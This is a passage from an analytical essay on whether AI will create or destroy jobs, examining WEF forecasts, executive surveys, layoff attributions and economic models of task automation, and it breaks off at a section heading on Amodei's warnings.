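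AI's net gain of 0.4 million jobs is the small difference between two large estimates. If losses were 3% higher than the estimated 18 million, the gain would become a loss. By comparison, growing working-age populations bring a net 11.2 million jobs in the new edition, and climate and energy trends bring 10.1 million. Almost none of the overall net gain comes from AI. That gain is larger than in the 2025 edition but smaller as a share of the jobs covered, at 6% instead of 7%.

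### How the totals became a forecast about AI

Commentators often leave out the causes other than AI. In a September Fortune commentary, *Over the last decade, we've invested in over 20 unicorns*, Navin Chaddha and Mark Minevich (2025), of the venture capital firm Mayfield, described the Forum's forecast as "92 million jobs being eliminated due to AI by 2030", about ten times the 9 million that the Forum attributes to AI. They presented the net gain of 78 million as an answer to panic about technology and concluded that technology "always creates more than it destroys", although the same forecast has robots destroying nearly 5 million more jobs than they create.

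Chaddha and Minevich made a better argument in the same article. They pointed out that global unemployment was 5.1% in 1991 and 4.89% in 2024, after three decades of rapid technological change. Economies have absorbed earlier waves of automation without lasting mass unemployment, so it is reasonable to doubt predictions of disaster. But the argument does not depend on the Forum's forecast, and it leaves open whether AI will be like the earlier waves.

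The trade publication eWeek, in *170 Million New Jobs, 92 Million Lost*, called the same totals an "AI Employment Paradox". The mistake reappeared on December 4, 2026, a day after the Forum published new numbers in its 2027 edition, when an Indian newspaper, The Avenue Mail, ran the headline *AI to create 217 million jobs, displace 128 million workers by 2032* (2026). The newspaper could easily have avoided it, since Euronews, in *WEF projects 89 million more jobs by 2032 despite AI disruption* (2026), had already reported that AI's net effect on job numbers was close to zero.

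Pessimists and optimists can both exaggerate AI's effect by attributing the whole forecast to it. The 92 million jobs lost are about ten times as many as the companies expected AI to eliminate, and the net gain of 78 million is more than 40 times the net gain they expected from AI.

### What a net world total leaves out

In a worldwide total, a new farm job in one country cancels out a lost office job in another. The Forum expects the largest gains in farm work, delivery driving, construction, shop sales and food processing, and the largest losses in clerical work. It applies one worldwide growth rate to each occupation, so its net gain of 78 million jobs cannot show where the new jobs will be. A gain in jobs also does not necessarily reduce unemployment. The Forum cites a World Bank estimate that 1.2 billion young people in emerging economies will reach working age over ten years, while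 those economies will add only 420 million jobs.

The totals also count a badly paid job the same as a well-paid one. For the 2025 edition, the payroll company ADP compared US wages across five levels of job preparation and found that the median wage rose by an average of 37% from one level to the next. If a bookkeeping job is lost and the clerk takes a new delivery job that requires less preparation, the number of jobs stays the same but the clerk will probably earn less. But 52% of the employers the Forum surveyed expected to spend a larger share of their revenue on wages by 2030, so the forecast does not imply that pay in general will fall.

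Many people who lose a job may not qualify for the new ones. Of the 15 fastest-growing occupations in the 2025 edition, 14 mainly require a university degree, but only seven of the 15 forecast to add the most jobs require an advanced degree. In the 2027 edition, the World Economic Forum traced the routes from shrinking occupations to growing ones for the first time. It found that 44% of the occupations most similar to a shrinking one were shrinking too, and that about six in ten routes to a growing occupation meant moving to a different field. Employers also expected 14 out of every 100 workers to need training but not get it, up from 11 two years earlier.

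The five-year total also doesn't show when jobs will be lost and created. If all 92 million losses came in the first two years, while the 170 million new jobs arrived evenly at 34 million a year, the world would have gained 68 million jobs and lost 92 million after two years, a net loss of 24 million. Employment would recover during the third year and finish 78 million higher, as forecast, but many people would have spent a long time out of work.

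### Earlier forecasts and newer scenarios

The Forum has made similar forecasts since the 2010s. In the press release *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* (2018), it estimated that technology could create 133 million jobs and displace 75 million by 2022. Two years later, it expected 97 million new jobs and 85 million losses across 15 industries, according to the Associated Press report *Study: COVID speeds up human vs machine standoff over work* (Keaten, 2020). The 2023 edition forecast 69 million jobs created and 83 million lost by 2027. Between that edition and the next, the forecast went from a net loss of 14 million jobs to a net gain of 78 million, although the number of jobs it covered also grew.

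Nobody appears to have published a sound check of whether these totals were accurate. Such a check would be hard because official statistics record how many people work in an occupation, but not which trend created or eliminated jobs. The pandemic also disrupted employment during the period the 2018 forecast covered.

The Forum's predictions about tasks are easier to check. In 2018 it reported that people performed 71% of work tasks and predicted that machines would perform more than people by 2025. In the survey for the 2025 edition, companies estimated that people did 47% of tasks mostly by themselves, technology did 22%, and the two shared 30%. The prediction comes true only if the shared work counts as machine work. Employers seem to have expected automation to spread faster than it did, which is some comfort to anyone worried about the newer forecasts of job losses. But these estimates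 predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

Expectations about particular occupations have also changed quickly. Employers in the 2023 edition expected moderate growth in the number of graphic designers, but two years later the report listed graphic design among the fastest-declining occupations. The expected gain in farmworkers fell from 35 million in the 2025 edition to 12 million in the 2027 edition, according to CFi.CN. That 23 million drop is more than 50 times AI's entire net contribution to the newer forecast.

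Between the two editions, in January 2026, the Forum published a white paper, *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), which describes four ways that AI and workers' skills could develop by 2030. A blog post on the paper (2026) lists them as supercharged progress, the age of displacement, the co-pilot economy and stalled progress. Among the executives whose views the Forum gathered, 54% expected AI to displace existing jobs and 24% expected it to create new ones, as Garduño (2026) reported in *AI, Talent Trends Define Four Futures of Work by 2030*. Those percentages count executives rather than jobs, so they do not contradict the small net gain in the Forum's forecasts, but they make it harder to present the Forum as confident that AI will create more work than it eliminates.

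### What employers can and cannot foresee

Employers are still a sensible group to ask, despite these problems. They know their budgets, their orders and which tasks they plan to automate, and they can see unfilled vacancies that the workers in Anthropic's survey could not. The Forum also asks about each occupation separately, which produces more useful answers than a general question about whether AI is good for jobs.

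Companies know much less about one another. If two supermarket chains each plan to win customers from the other and hire 1,000 people, they cannot both succeed. Adding up their plans would count 2,000 new jobs where there may be none. The survey also leaves out businesses that do not exist yet, which could create jobs or take customers from the companies that answered.

The World Economic Forum also found that 41% of employers expected to cut staff as AI became able to do more of their work, while 77% planned to train existing staff to work alongside AI and 47% planned to move people out of jobs that AI disrupts. A company could choose several of these answers, so one that plans to retrain its accountants may also plan to employ fewer of them. The 41% is a share of companies, so a company that intends to cut ten jobs counts as much as one that intends to cut 10,000.

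## What chief executives say they will do with headcount

By the time Martin published his post in late April 2026, an optimist could cite newer surveys than the World Economic Forum's. Consulting firms had asked hundreds of chief executives (CEOs) about AI and hiring, and in two of these surveys most said AI was leading them to hire more people. Executives surveyed by central banks and an investment bank gave less encouraging answers.

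### Plans for hiring and for headcount

In Teneo's *AI*, a chapter of the advisory firm's 2026 outlook, 67% of CEOs said AI was increasing their entry-level headcount, and 58% said the same of senior leadership. The mid-career figure was 68%, as Wladawsky-Berger (2026) transcribed it from the firm's chart. Between October 14 and November 10, 2025, Teneo asked more than 350 CEOs of public companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, "How has AI changed your hiring strategy at the following levels?" The question is about changes AI has already made, but Teneo presents the answers as expectations for 2026.

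In the same survey, only "nearly half" of CEOs and investors were preparing to increase hiring in 2026. The two results can both be true, since a company might add engineers because of AI and still hire fewer people overall because sales are weak. Teneo cautioned that the expected rise in hiring "does not signal a long-term upward curve".

Few of the CEOs ran companies with revenue of $10 billion or more. Among CEOs of smaller companies, 80% expected the world economy to improve in early 2026, compared with 31% at the larger ones. The overall figure was 73%, which implies that about six in seven respondents ran the smaller companies (0.86 × 80 + 0.14 × 31 ≈ 73).

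The accounting and consulting firm KPMG asked CEOs of large US companies about AI's effect on their staffing in 2026. According to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026), 55% expected to increase hiring as a direct result of AI, 36% expected no change and 9% planned to reduce their workforce. But more hiring does not always mean more staff. A company of 1,000 people that hires 120 this year, up from its usual 100, still shrinks by 30 if 150 leave.

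The consulting firm Oliver Wyman and the New York Stock Exchange asked CEOs directly about headcount, and the answers were much gloomier. *The CEO Agenda 2026* (Kreacic, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 415 CEOs around the world between January 12 and March 13, 2026, about their plans for the next one to two years. Of these, 45% planned to keep headcount flat and 29% planned to cut it by more than 5%. The remaining 26% include any who planned a smaller cut, so at most about a quarter of the CEOs planned to grow headcount.

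Junior staff fared worst, with 43% of CEOs reducing junior roles, up from 17% a year earlier, and 33% shifting their workforce toward mid-level roles. Fortune (2026) reported that only 17% planned to increase the share of junior roles. The rise from 17% to 43% may partly reflect a change in respondents, since Oliver Wyman Forum's *The CEO Agenda 2025* covered 165 CEOs, all from companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange, and the 2026 survey added private companies.

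Even so, these answers are hard to reconcile with Teneo's 67%. A growing company can employ more junior staff even as their share of its workforce falls. If it goes from 400 juniors among 1,000 employees to 420 among 1,200, their share falls from 40% to 35%. But a company that keeps its headcount flat can reduce the junior share only by employing fewer juniors, and flat headcount was the most common plan.

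### Counting companies and counting jobs

Even if every CEO answers accurately and does exactly as planned, a majority planning to hire would not guarantee more jobs, because these percentages, like the Forum's figure for employers planning cuts, are shares of companies rather than jobs. If 67 companies each add 10 people and 33 each cut 100, they add 670 jobs and cut 3,300, for a net loss of 2,630.

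*How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of finance chiefs by researchers from the Atlanta and Richmond Federal Reserve Banks and Duke University. They asked over 700 US executives how AI had affected their companies' headcount in 2025 and how they expected it to in 2026. Most answered in November and December 2025. On average, the reported effect for 2025 and the expected effect for 2026 were both close to zero, though large companies expected to cut 0.8% of their staff in 2026 because of AI. The researchers concluded that companies did not plan to reduce headcount in the near term.

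Two months later, they published estimates in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) that gave more weight to companies with more employees. They estimate that AI will reduce US employment by about 502,000 jobs in 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 262,000 to 741,000. This is less than 0.4% of the workforce. Large companies, those with at least 500 employees, now expect to cut 0.7% of their jobs, while smaller companies expect a tiny increase. More than half of the lost jobs are in high-skill services such as professional work, and another 111,000 are in finance.

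The split between small and large employers also appears in two other surveys. Morgan Stanley's *AI's Impact Accelerates* (2026) covers companies in industries where the bank expected AI to have large effects soon. De Lima, Johnston and Malin, of the data company S&P Global, asked businesses whether AI was raising or lowering their employment and subtracted the share reporting a fall from the share reporting a rise.

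| Survey | What it measures | Small companies | Large companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baslandze and colleagues | Expected change in jobs due to AI, 2026 | +0.1% | −0.7% |
| Morgan Stanley | Reported change in jobs due to AI, past 12 months | +4% (under 49 staff) | −15% (501 to 1,000 staff) |
| De Lima and colleagues | Companies expecting gains minus companies expecting losses, next 12 months | +3 points | −13 points |

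The figures differ in kind and size, but in all three, small companies add jobs and large ones cut them. De Lima and colleagues suggest that small teams use AI to take on more work, while large companies are better organized to redesign jobs around it. Because small companies far outnumber large ones, a simple count of employers will tend to suggest a better outlook for employment than a count of jobs.

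### What executives estimate AI has done

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these surveys, which drew on panels of executives run by the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia. Nearly 6,000 executives took part between November 2025 and January 2026. More than 90% said AI had not affected employment at their company over the previous three years.

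Chief executives expected the next three years to be different, with an average headcount reduction of 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries by 2028. Respondents chose from five categories, and the researchers counted a large effect as plus or minus 7.5%, a small one as plus or minus 2.5%, and no effect as zero. Of the respondents, 63% expected no effect, 18% a small reduction and 8% a large one, which leaves about 11% expecting an increase. US executives expected an average reduction of 1.2%, or roughly 0.4% a year, close to the finance chiefs' estimate for 2026.

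US employees answered the same questions and, on average, expected AI to increase employment at their company by 0.5% over three years. They were more optimistic than their bosses, which is the opposite of the pattern in the optimistic reading, where workers are frightened and employers are reassuring.

Yotzov and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out jobs at new companies and any that follow if AI lowers prices or raises incomes and people spend the difference. A reduction of 0.7% at existing companies is small enough for such gains to outweigh it, so an optimist can still reasonably argue that AI will create jobs overall. That argument would depend on new companies and extra consumer spending rather than on what chief executives plan to do.

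Morgan Stanley's figures are much more worrying. The bank surveyed 935 executives at companies that had used AI for at least a year in five sectors: consumer staples retail, real estate, transport, healthcare equipment and services, and cars. On average, they said AI had led them to eliminate 11% of jobs over 12 months and leave another 12% unfilled, while new hires added 18%. The bank reports a net loss of 4%, although the rounded figures give 5%. US companies reported a net gain of 2%. British companies reported a loss of 8%, according to Carrier Management (2026).

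A second round covered banking, software, computer hardware, semiconductors and professional services. Pound Sterling Live's *Bank of England Faces Mounting AI-induced Labour Shock* reported a net loss of 5% in these sectors, with a 6% loss in Britain and a 1% gain in Germany.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Yotzov and colleagues, whose British executives estimated that AI had lowered employment by 0.14% over three years. Morgan Stanley chose exposed sectors and experienced users of AI, which must explain part of the difference but is unlikely to explain all of it. About 71% of the British companies in the central bank survey already used AI, and even if they had accounted for the whole reduction, their average would be only 0.2%. Stephen Byrd, Morgan Stanley's head of thematic research, called the firm's own results a likely "worst-case scenario".

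The central bank surveys are the safer guide to the whole economy. They cover nearly all industries, and the Atlanta Fed verifies its respondents' identities and does not pay them. Yotzov and colleagues warn that paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors. Morgan Stanley's results are more useful as a sign of which employers might cut jobs first.

### From plan to outcome

Executives can be good at predicting their own companies' headcount. Yotzov and colleagues compared the year-ahead employment forecasts in their panels with the same companies' later employment, and the two matched closely. This is a reason to take executives' headcount plans seriously, including the small planned reductions. But the comparison covered total employment over one year, and it is harder to estimate how much AI will change employment over three years.

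Many companies are also planning before they know what AI will do for them. In the Oliver Wyman survey, 67% of CEOs were still mainly planning or piloting AI, and 53% said it was too early to judge the return on it. The CEOs spent half their planning time on periods of less than a year. Some will leave before they can carry out their plans, since companies replaced 11% of CEOs in 2025.

In early 2025, British executives in the Bank of England's panel expected AI to reduce employment by 0.8% over three years, and by the following winter they expected 1.4%. Companies can reduce hiring without announcing job cuts, and the executives who expected a reduction and explained how it would happen said about two-thirds of it would come from hiring fewer people rather than from more people leaving.

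### Layoffs blamed on AI

Announced layoffs are easier to see, but an employer's stated reason for them is only a claim. Fortune (2026) contrasted the finance chiefs' mild forecasts with the payments company Block, which cut about 40% of its staff, or more than 4,000 people, and attributed the cut to AI. The software company Atlassian cut 10%. Block's layoffs equal less than 1% of the 502,000 jobs the finance chiefs expected AI to eliminate in 2026, so even a very prominent case is weak evidence of the total.

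Employers have reasons to exaggerate AI's part in layoffs. A chief executive who blames AI can present a shrinking company as a modern one instead of admitting to weak sales or overhiring. Investors may approve too. Pound Sterling Live reported that Morgan Stanley found European stock markets had increasingly rewarded companies that kept reducing headcount. Experts warned in ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI as a “license to reduce headcount”* that managers might be cutting staff prematurely.

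AI can also lead to layoffs without doing anyone's work. Brady (2026) argued in *AI isn't killing jobs yet* that CEOs were using layoffs to help pay for a $2.5 trillion race to build AI. Suppose a company dismisses 100 salespeople and spends their wages on data centers. They lost their jobs because of AI, but no AI system is doing their selling. If the investment does not pay off, the company may need salespeople again. When a layoff announcement mentions only "AI", readers cannot tell whether software has taken over the work or the company is cutting wages to fund AI.

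De Lima and colleagues found that 83% of the companies in the S&P Global 1200, an index of large listed companies, had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier. Among large companies in their own survey, the share that blamed AI for job losses was only 8 percentage points higher than the share that credited it with job gains. They concluded that other causes of job losses were often at least as important as AI.

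Companies also have reasons to play down cuts. Managers who need employees to help introduce AI have little to gain from telling them it will eliminate their jobs. AI companies want customers and governments to welcome their products. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, both known for warning about job losses, said in 2026 that their predictions had been wrong. Business Chief's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs Reverse Stance on AI Layoffs* noted that both companies were preparing to go public. Altman and Amodei may have been responding to the evidence, since large job losses had not appeared, but the timing is a reason to rely on data rather than on their changes of mind.

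### Intentions later in 2026

CEOs were more hopeful in some later surveys. Hoffman (2026) cites a survey by the consultancy EY-Parthenon in which the share of CEOs who expected AI to bring significant headcount reductions fell from about 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026. In October, KPMG found that nearly nine in ten of 400 US CEOs expected to hire more workers (*Nearly 9 In 10 CEOs Expect To Hire More Workers Despite AI*, International Business Times, 2026). That share is not directly comparable with the 55% from March, which counted only CEOs who expected to hire more as a direct result of AI.

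*Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026), a smaller study, reports what companies were doing, based on 66 interviews conducted in November at 58 companies that use Claude. According to Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026), two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without the extra staff they would once have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. All the companies were Anthropic's customers, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

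One of the companies used an AI agent to check documents against its approval rules, then cut its planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90%. If it had planned to hire 50 and now hires four, its CEO can truthfully say in a survey that the company is hiring and has laid nobody off. The 46 canceled hires reduce gross job creation and don't count as job losses.

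## Whether automating tasks leaves jobs in place

The slogan that AI replaces tasks, not people, combines three claims: that AI has not automated every task in any occupation, that occupations survive when AI takes over some of their tasks, and that employers still need as many people in those occupations. Only the third concerns the number of jobs, and it does not follow from the other two. A company that uses an AI agent and hires four document reviewers instead of 50 still has document reviewers, and the agent evidently cannot do everything they do, but the company offers 46 fewer jobs.

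Looking only at an occupation's remaining tasks, or at the pay of the people doing them, can miss large job losses. *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, cites an analysis of travel agents by Ernie Tedeschi, an economist at the payments company Stripe. US travel agencies have about half as many people on their payrolls as in 2000, almost certainly because of technology. Yet the occupation still exists, and software has not taken over all of its tasks. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the overall average in 2000 to 99% in 2025.

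An occupation also doesn't necessarily shrink because a technology could do much of its work. In the March 2026 study that introduced observed exposure, Anthropic cited a prominent estimate that about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing at a healthy rate.

### How much more customers must buy

Suppose AI cuts the labor needed for each unit of a service by a share s. If s is 0.3, work that used to take ten hours takes seven. Suppose also that labor is the only cost and the whole saving reaches the customer, so the price falls by 30% too. If the price elasticity of demand is e, the quantity sold changes by a factor of (1 − s)^(−e). Each unit takes (1 − s) times as much labor as before, so the total demand for labor changes by this factor:

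(1 − s) × (1 − s)^(−e) = (1 − s)^(1 − e)

At an elasticity of 0.5, the 30% price cut raises sales by about 20%. That isn't enough to offset the labor saved on each unit, so employers need 16% less labor overall (1.195 × 0.7 ≈ 0.84). At an elasticity of 1, the two effects cancel and the amount of labor needed stays the same. At 1.5, sales rise by 71% and employers need 20% more labor.

Most services have costs besides labor, such as rent, equipment and the AI itself. If labor makes up 60% of the cost, saving 30% of the labor lowers the price by only 18%, so customers have less reason to buy more.

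| Price elasticity of demand | Change in labor needed if labor is the whole cost | Change in labor needed if labor is 60% of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −16% | −23% |
| 1 | 0% | −15% |
| 1.5 | +20% | −6% |
| 2 | +43% | +4% |

When labor is 60% of the cost, employment holds steady only if the price elasticity of demand is about 1.8. If employers also keep half the saving as profit, the price falls by only 9%, and the elasticity needed to keep employment steady rises to about 3.8.

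Elasticity can also change as a market fills up. In the 1890s, large teams built each car by hand. Starting in 1913, Henry Ford's assembly line cut the labor needed per car. The Atlantic's *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs* recounts that employment in the industry did not collapse, because far more people could now afford a car. But a16z concedes in a footnote that a household with two cars has little use for a third. Suppose labor is the only cost and a technology cuts labor per unit by 30% three times, with an elasticity of 1.5 the first time and 0.5 after that. An occupation with 100 jobs would grow to 120, fall back to 100 and then shrink to 84. Job growth in the early years of automation is therefore weak evidence about later years.

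Demand for a single company's product is usually more elastic than demand across its whole market, because a lower price also wins customers from competitors. A design studio that uses AI to halve its prices may need more designers, even as competing studios close and the total number of designers falls.

### Tasks lost and tasks gained

This calculation assumes that people's remaining tasks stay the same. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed a framework that also allows for new ones. When a machine takes over tasks that people used to do, the demand for labor falls, which they call the displacement effect. (It concerns tasks, so it can occur without anyone losing a job.) Cheaper production raises output, and with it the demand for people in the tasks that machines have not taken over. This is the productivity effect. The reinstatement effect occurs when technology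 creates new tasks that people do better than machines. In simplified form:

change in demand for labor = productivity effect + reinstatement effect − displacement effect

Spreadsheets took over much of a bookkeeper's arithmetic, but they also gave financial analysts more to do by making it practical to compare a dozen versions of a budget. By a16z's count, the United States lost about one million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts, a net gain of about half a million jobs. Many of the bookkeepers may not have been able to become analysts, though.

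New tasks do not always arrive fast enough to replace those lost to automation. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that the creation of new tasks for workers (reinstatement) in the United States roughly matched the loss of tasks to automation (displacement) for four decades after the Second World War, but fell behind it after 1987.

AI has already created some new tasks for people. Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* cites research by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that Danish employers gave workers new tasks overseeing AI, integrating it and generating content with it, with no measurable effect on average pay or hours. It is less clear whether people will keep getting the new tasks as AI improves, because an AI model, unlike a spreadsheet, might be able to do the analyst's job. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *What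 will our economic future look like?*, AI outperforms people at the vast majority of knowledge work and creates essentially no new knowledge tasks for them. The economy grows by 15% a year while unemployment rises above the levels of an ordinary recession. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, the productivity effect is enormous and the reinstatement effect has almost disappeared from office work. Anthropic thinks this would probably require self-improving AI and rapid adoption.

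Acemoglu, long a skeptic about AI's economic impact, has become more worried about jobs. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* reports that in late 2024 he estimated AI would be ready to take over, or at least heavily assist with, only about 5% of jobs within a decade. In July 2026, he told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI would likely displace 10% of jobs within a decade. His estimate of displacement has therefore more than doubled, since the earlier figure included jobs in which AI would only help.

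### Jobs whose tasks separate easily

Even when AI can do a task, an employer may gain little by taking it away from the person who does it now. Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu distinguish weak bundles, which are jobs whose tasks could easily be split among different workers, from strong bundles, which are jobs where the same person has to do several tasks for any of them to go well.

The Atlantic gives a recruiter as an example of a weak bundle. AI now sifts the résumés, and the recruiter spends the time saved interviewing candidates and negotiating offers, which he can do just as well without having read every application. A trial lawyer's job is a strong bundle. Most of the hours go into reading cases and drafting arguments, much of which a language model could do. But a lawyer who had not done the reading would struggle to cross-examine a witness or answer an unexpected question from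 the judge.

Garicano, Li and Wu predict that employment in strong bundles will resist automation until AI becomes extremely capable. According to Noahpinion, they expect jobs in weak bundles to decline once demand becomes so inelastic that customers no longer want much more of the cheaper output. Until then, the recruiter can spend the time saved on more recruiting. Strong bundles could lose their protection abruptly, because once an AI system can do nearly everything in the job, there is no longer a reason to keep the tasks together.

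Employers also have some control over how tightly they bundle tasks into jobs. Junior lawyers already do much of the research for seniors who appear in court, so a firm that automated research could keep all of those seniors and still hire fewer juniors.

Radiology is the optimists' favorite example. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. US regulators have since approved more than 1,000 AI tools for radiology, some more accurate than specialists at particular tasks. Yet The Atlantic reports that the number of radiologists has risen by 17% since 2016, vacancy rates are near record highs, and the average salary has gone from about $350,000 to $570,000.

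Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work, and the rest is hard to separate from it. Bersin reports in *Why AI Is A Massive Job-Creation Technology, Despite What You Think* that patients have also been getting many more scans, and he credits AI with making imaging cheaper to provide. If he is right, radiology combines a strong bundle with growing demand, the best conditions for an occupation to survive automation. But an aging population needs more scans with or without AI, and growth of 17% over a decade is only about 1.6% a year. High vacancies and rapidly rising pay also suggest a shortage of radiologists, so hospitals could automate a good deal before they had too many.

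Pairing doctors with AI may not always produce the best results. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes a study in which an AI tool outperformed two-thirds of the radiologists, yet giving radiologists its predictions did not improve their performance on average. They often overrode the tool when it was confident, because they did not know when to trust it. Better training might fix this. If it doesn't, hospitals will have a reason to let AI read some scans alone, and radiologists' jobs will depend more on their other tasks and on demand for people to oversee the AI.

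### The case for job creation in spring 2026

In spring 2026, a16z, the computer scientist Andrew Ng and the workplace analyst Josh Bersin each argued that AI would create jobs. a16z called the fear of permanent mass unemployment a new version of the "lump-of-labor" fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so any work machines do leaves less for people. The firm argued that human wants keep growing, and that when something becomes cheap, people buy more of it or spend the savings on something else. It also cited the Jevons paradox, the 19th-century observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase the total amount people use.

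Its main historical example is farming, which employed roughly a third of US workers in the early 20th century and about 2% in 2017. Farm output almost tripled, but the labor needed per unit fell much faster than output grew, and employment shifted to factories, shops, hospitals and offices. The firm also points to electricity, which led factories to reorganize and created new consumer industries. Around 1900, only 5% of US factories used electricity to power their machines, but by 1930 it supplied almost 80% of manufacturing power.

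These examples support net job creation much better than they support the idea that automated jobs stay in place. Farming, bookkeeping and travel agencies all shrank, and most of the new jobs were in other occupations. An optimist can drop the slogan about tasks and still believe that total employment will grow, as the labor economist Kathryn Anne Edwards does in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*. She expects companies to run with fewer people. But if a firm needs 20 people where it once needed 200, she expects the vast majority of the other 180 to find jobs, since the average spell of unemployment lasts less than three months. The US economy recovered even from the layoffs of 2020, though the labor market took three years and the government spent heavily to support incomes.

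*AI Happens* (2026) raises two objections to the historical case. One is that displaced workers bear the cost of retraining, moving and years of lower wages, while the owners of the new tools collect the gains. Acemoglu attributes about half the rise in US income inequality since 1980 to automation that replaced mid-wage workers. Even if a forecast of more jobs in the long run is right, this objection is a reason not to treat the forecast as reassurance for today's workers.

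The other objection is to the forecast itself. The economists Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas describe an "AI layoff trap", in which a company that automates keeps all the savings on wages, while the loss of its former workers' spending hurts every company that sold to them. Each company can therefore have a reason to automate more than is good for companies as a group. The argument holds only if displaced workers stay unemployed or poorly paid long enough to cut their spending, and if owners don't spend their gains instead. a16z addresses the second condition by arguing that newly rich people create whole service industries.

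A stronger objection than either of these is that AI may do the new work as well. Farm workers could move to factories because tractors could not run a production line. a16z argues that demand for thinking is nowhere near its limit, given how much remains to be done in robotics, space and biotechnology. Even if that is true, demand for payroll processing could run out, and machines could do much of the extra thinking.

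Ng and Bersin rely heavily on software engineering, where AI has advanced furthest. In *AI Will Not Destroy the Job Market*, Ng wrote that hiring of software engineers remained strong, that US unemployment was a healthy 4.3% and that AI was creating far more jobs than it destroyed. He gave no figures for jobs created or destroyed. He also accused AI companies of exaggerating the threat to justify their prices. Business software typically costs $100 to $1,000 per user a year, but $10,000 looks reasonable for a product that can replace an employee who earns $100,000. The accusation is plausible, though optimists have financial interests too, since a16z invests in AI companies and Ng's company teaches people to use AI.

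Bersin reports that software salaries rose by more than 15% in a year, while the number of job postings hardly changed. Steady postings fall well short of the "massive" job creation in his title. He also reports that entry-level coding and testing are slowly declining, and compares this to the end of the typing pool. The comparison undermines his claim that technology changes jobs without eliminating them, because companies no longer have typing pools.

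His medical example has a similar weakness. He says postings in imaging and medical diagnostics rose 35% in a year, and takes this as evidence against the prediction that AI would make X-ray technicians obsolete. But much of a technician's work is positioning patients and operating machines, which scan-reading software does not do.

### McCrory's one-year forecast

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, made a more careful case in his essay *Why hasn't AI increased unemployment?*, posted on X on July 22, 2026. The AI Daily Brief's *Why AI Hasn't Increased Unemployment, According to Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI so far looks like a "skill-biased, labor-augmenting technology", meaning one that helps skilled people most and adds to what workers can do instead of replacing them.

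McCrory estimates that the output of AI systems, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025, and about a fifth of US companies use AI. Yet unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, there was roughly one vacancy for every unemployed person, and layoffs were at pre-pandemic levels. He also found that unemployment had not risen faster in occupations where people use Claude to automate many tasks, which agrees with an analysis by the Stanford institute SIEPR.

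McCrory found that Claude does not systematically do all the tasks of any occupation in the US government's O*NET list. 新智元's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the essay, lists coordinating people, meeting them face to face and handling physical objects as the tasks that typically remain. McCrory calls these tasks weak links, a term from work by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. They limit how much AI can raise total output, and they make people who can do them more valuable.

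McCrory's best example is software. After companies introduced coding agents, lines of code grew 10- to 20-fold, but software releases rose by only 30%, because people still had to test, design and decide what to build. Use of the resulting applications did not grow at all. The gap between code and releases supports McCrory's argument, since it means AI saved much less labor per product than the growth in code suggests. The flat usage gives less support to the expectation that cheaper software will greatly increase demand.

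McCrory also argues that experts still get more out of AI. Claude tends to do its most complex work for users who give it expert instructions, and people who have used it for six months have more successful conversations. Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026) quotes his reasoning that this learning effect would not appear if AI were good enough by itself. In seven months of data from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, people who knew more about the subject succeeded more often and recovered better from Claude's mistakes.

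This evidence is strong on AI's present limits but weaker on the number of jobs. Almost every occupation includes some task that requires conversation or physical work, so an occupation could lose most of its workers and still not count as fully automated. A low unemployment rate is good evidence against mass joblessness, but occupations can still shrink if their workers find other jobs, as some travel agents did. Trace Cohen, responding to the essay, suggested that the effect might appear first as fewer junior roles and slower replacement of people who leave. McCrory acknowledged that hiring of young workers had weakened in highly exposed occupations, though he found it hard to separate AI's effect from the largest cooling of the US labor market on record outside a recession.

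McCrory was more direct about individual losses in September. At a Harvard forum, the economist Jason Furman asked whether an AI model that replaced his research assistant would augment work or displace it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026), McCrory answered that it would do both, augmenting Furman and displacing the assistant. From Furman's point of view, AI would have replaced only a set of tasks, but those tasks were the assistant's job.

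McCrory forecasts that AI will not have noticeably raised unemployment by July 2027. According to 新智元, his analysis would need revising if unemployment rose faster in highly exposed occupations than in others, or if human expertise started to matter less when people work with AI agents. The unemployment figures are public, but they would change only after people had lost jobs or failed to find them. The value of expertise might fall sooner, although the evidence for this comes largely from Anthropic's own usage data. IT之家's *Anthropic首席经济学家：短期内AI不会取代大量工作岗位* (2026) reported that McCrory expects expertise may matter less as models improve. He also argues that even if AI automated research and so sped up its own development, tasks that resist automation could limit how quickly people lose work.

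### Amodei's warnings

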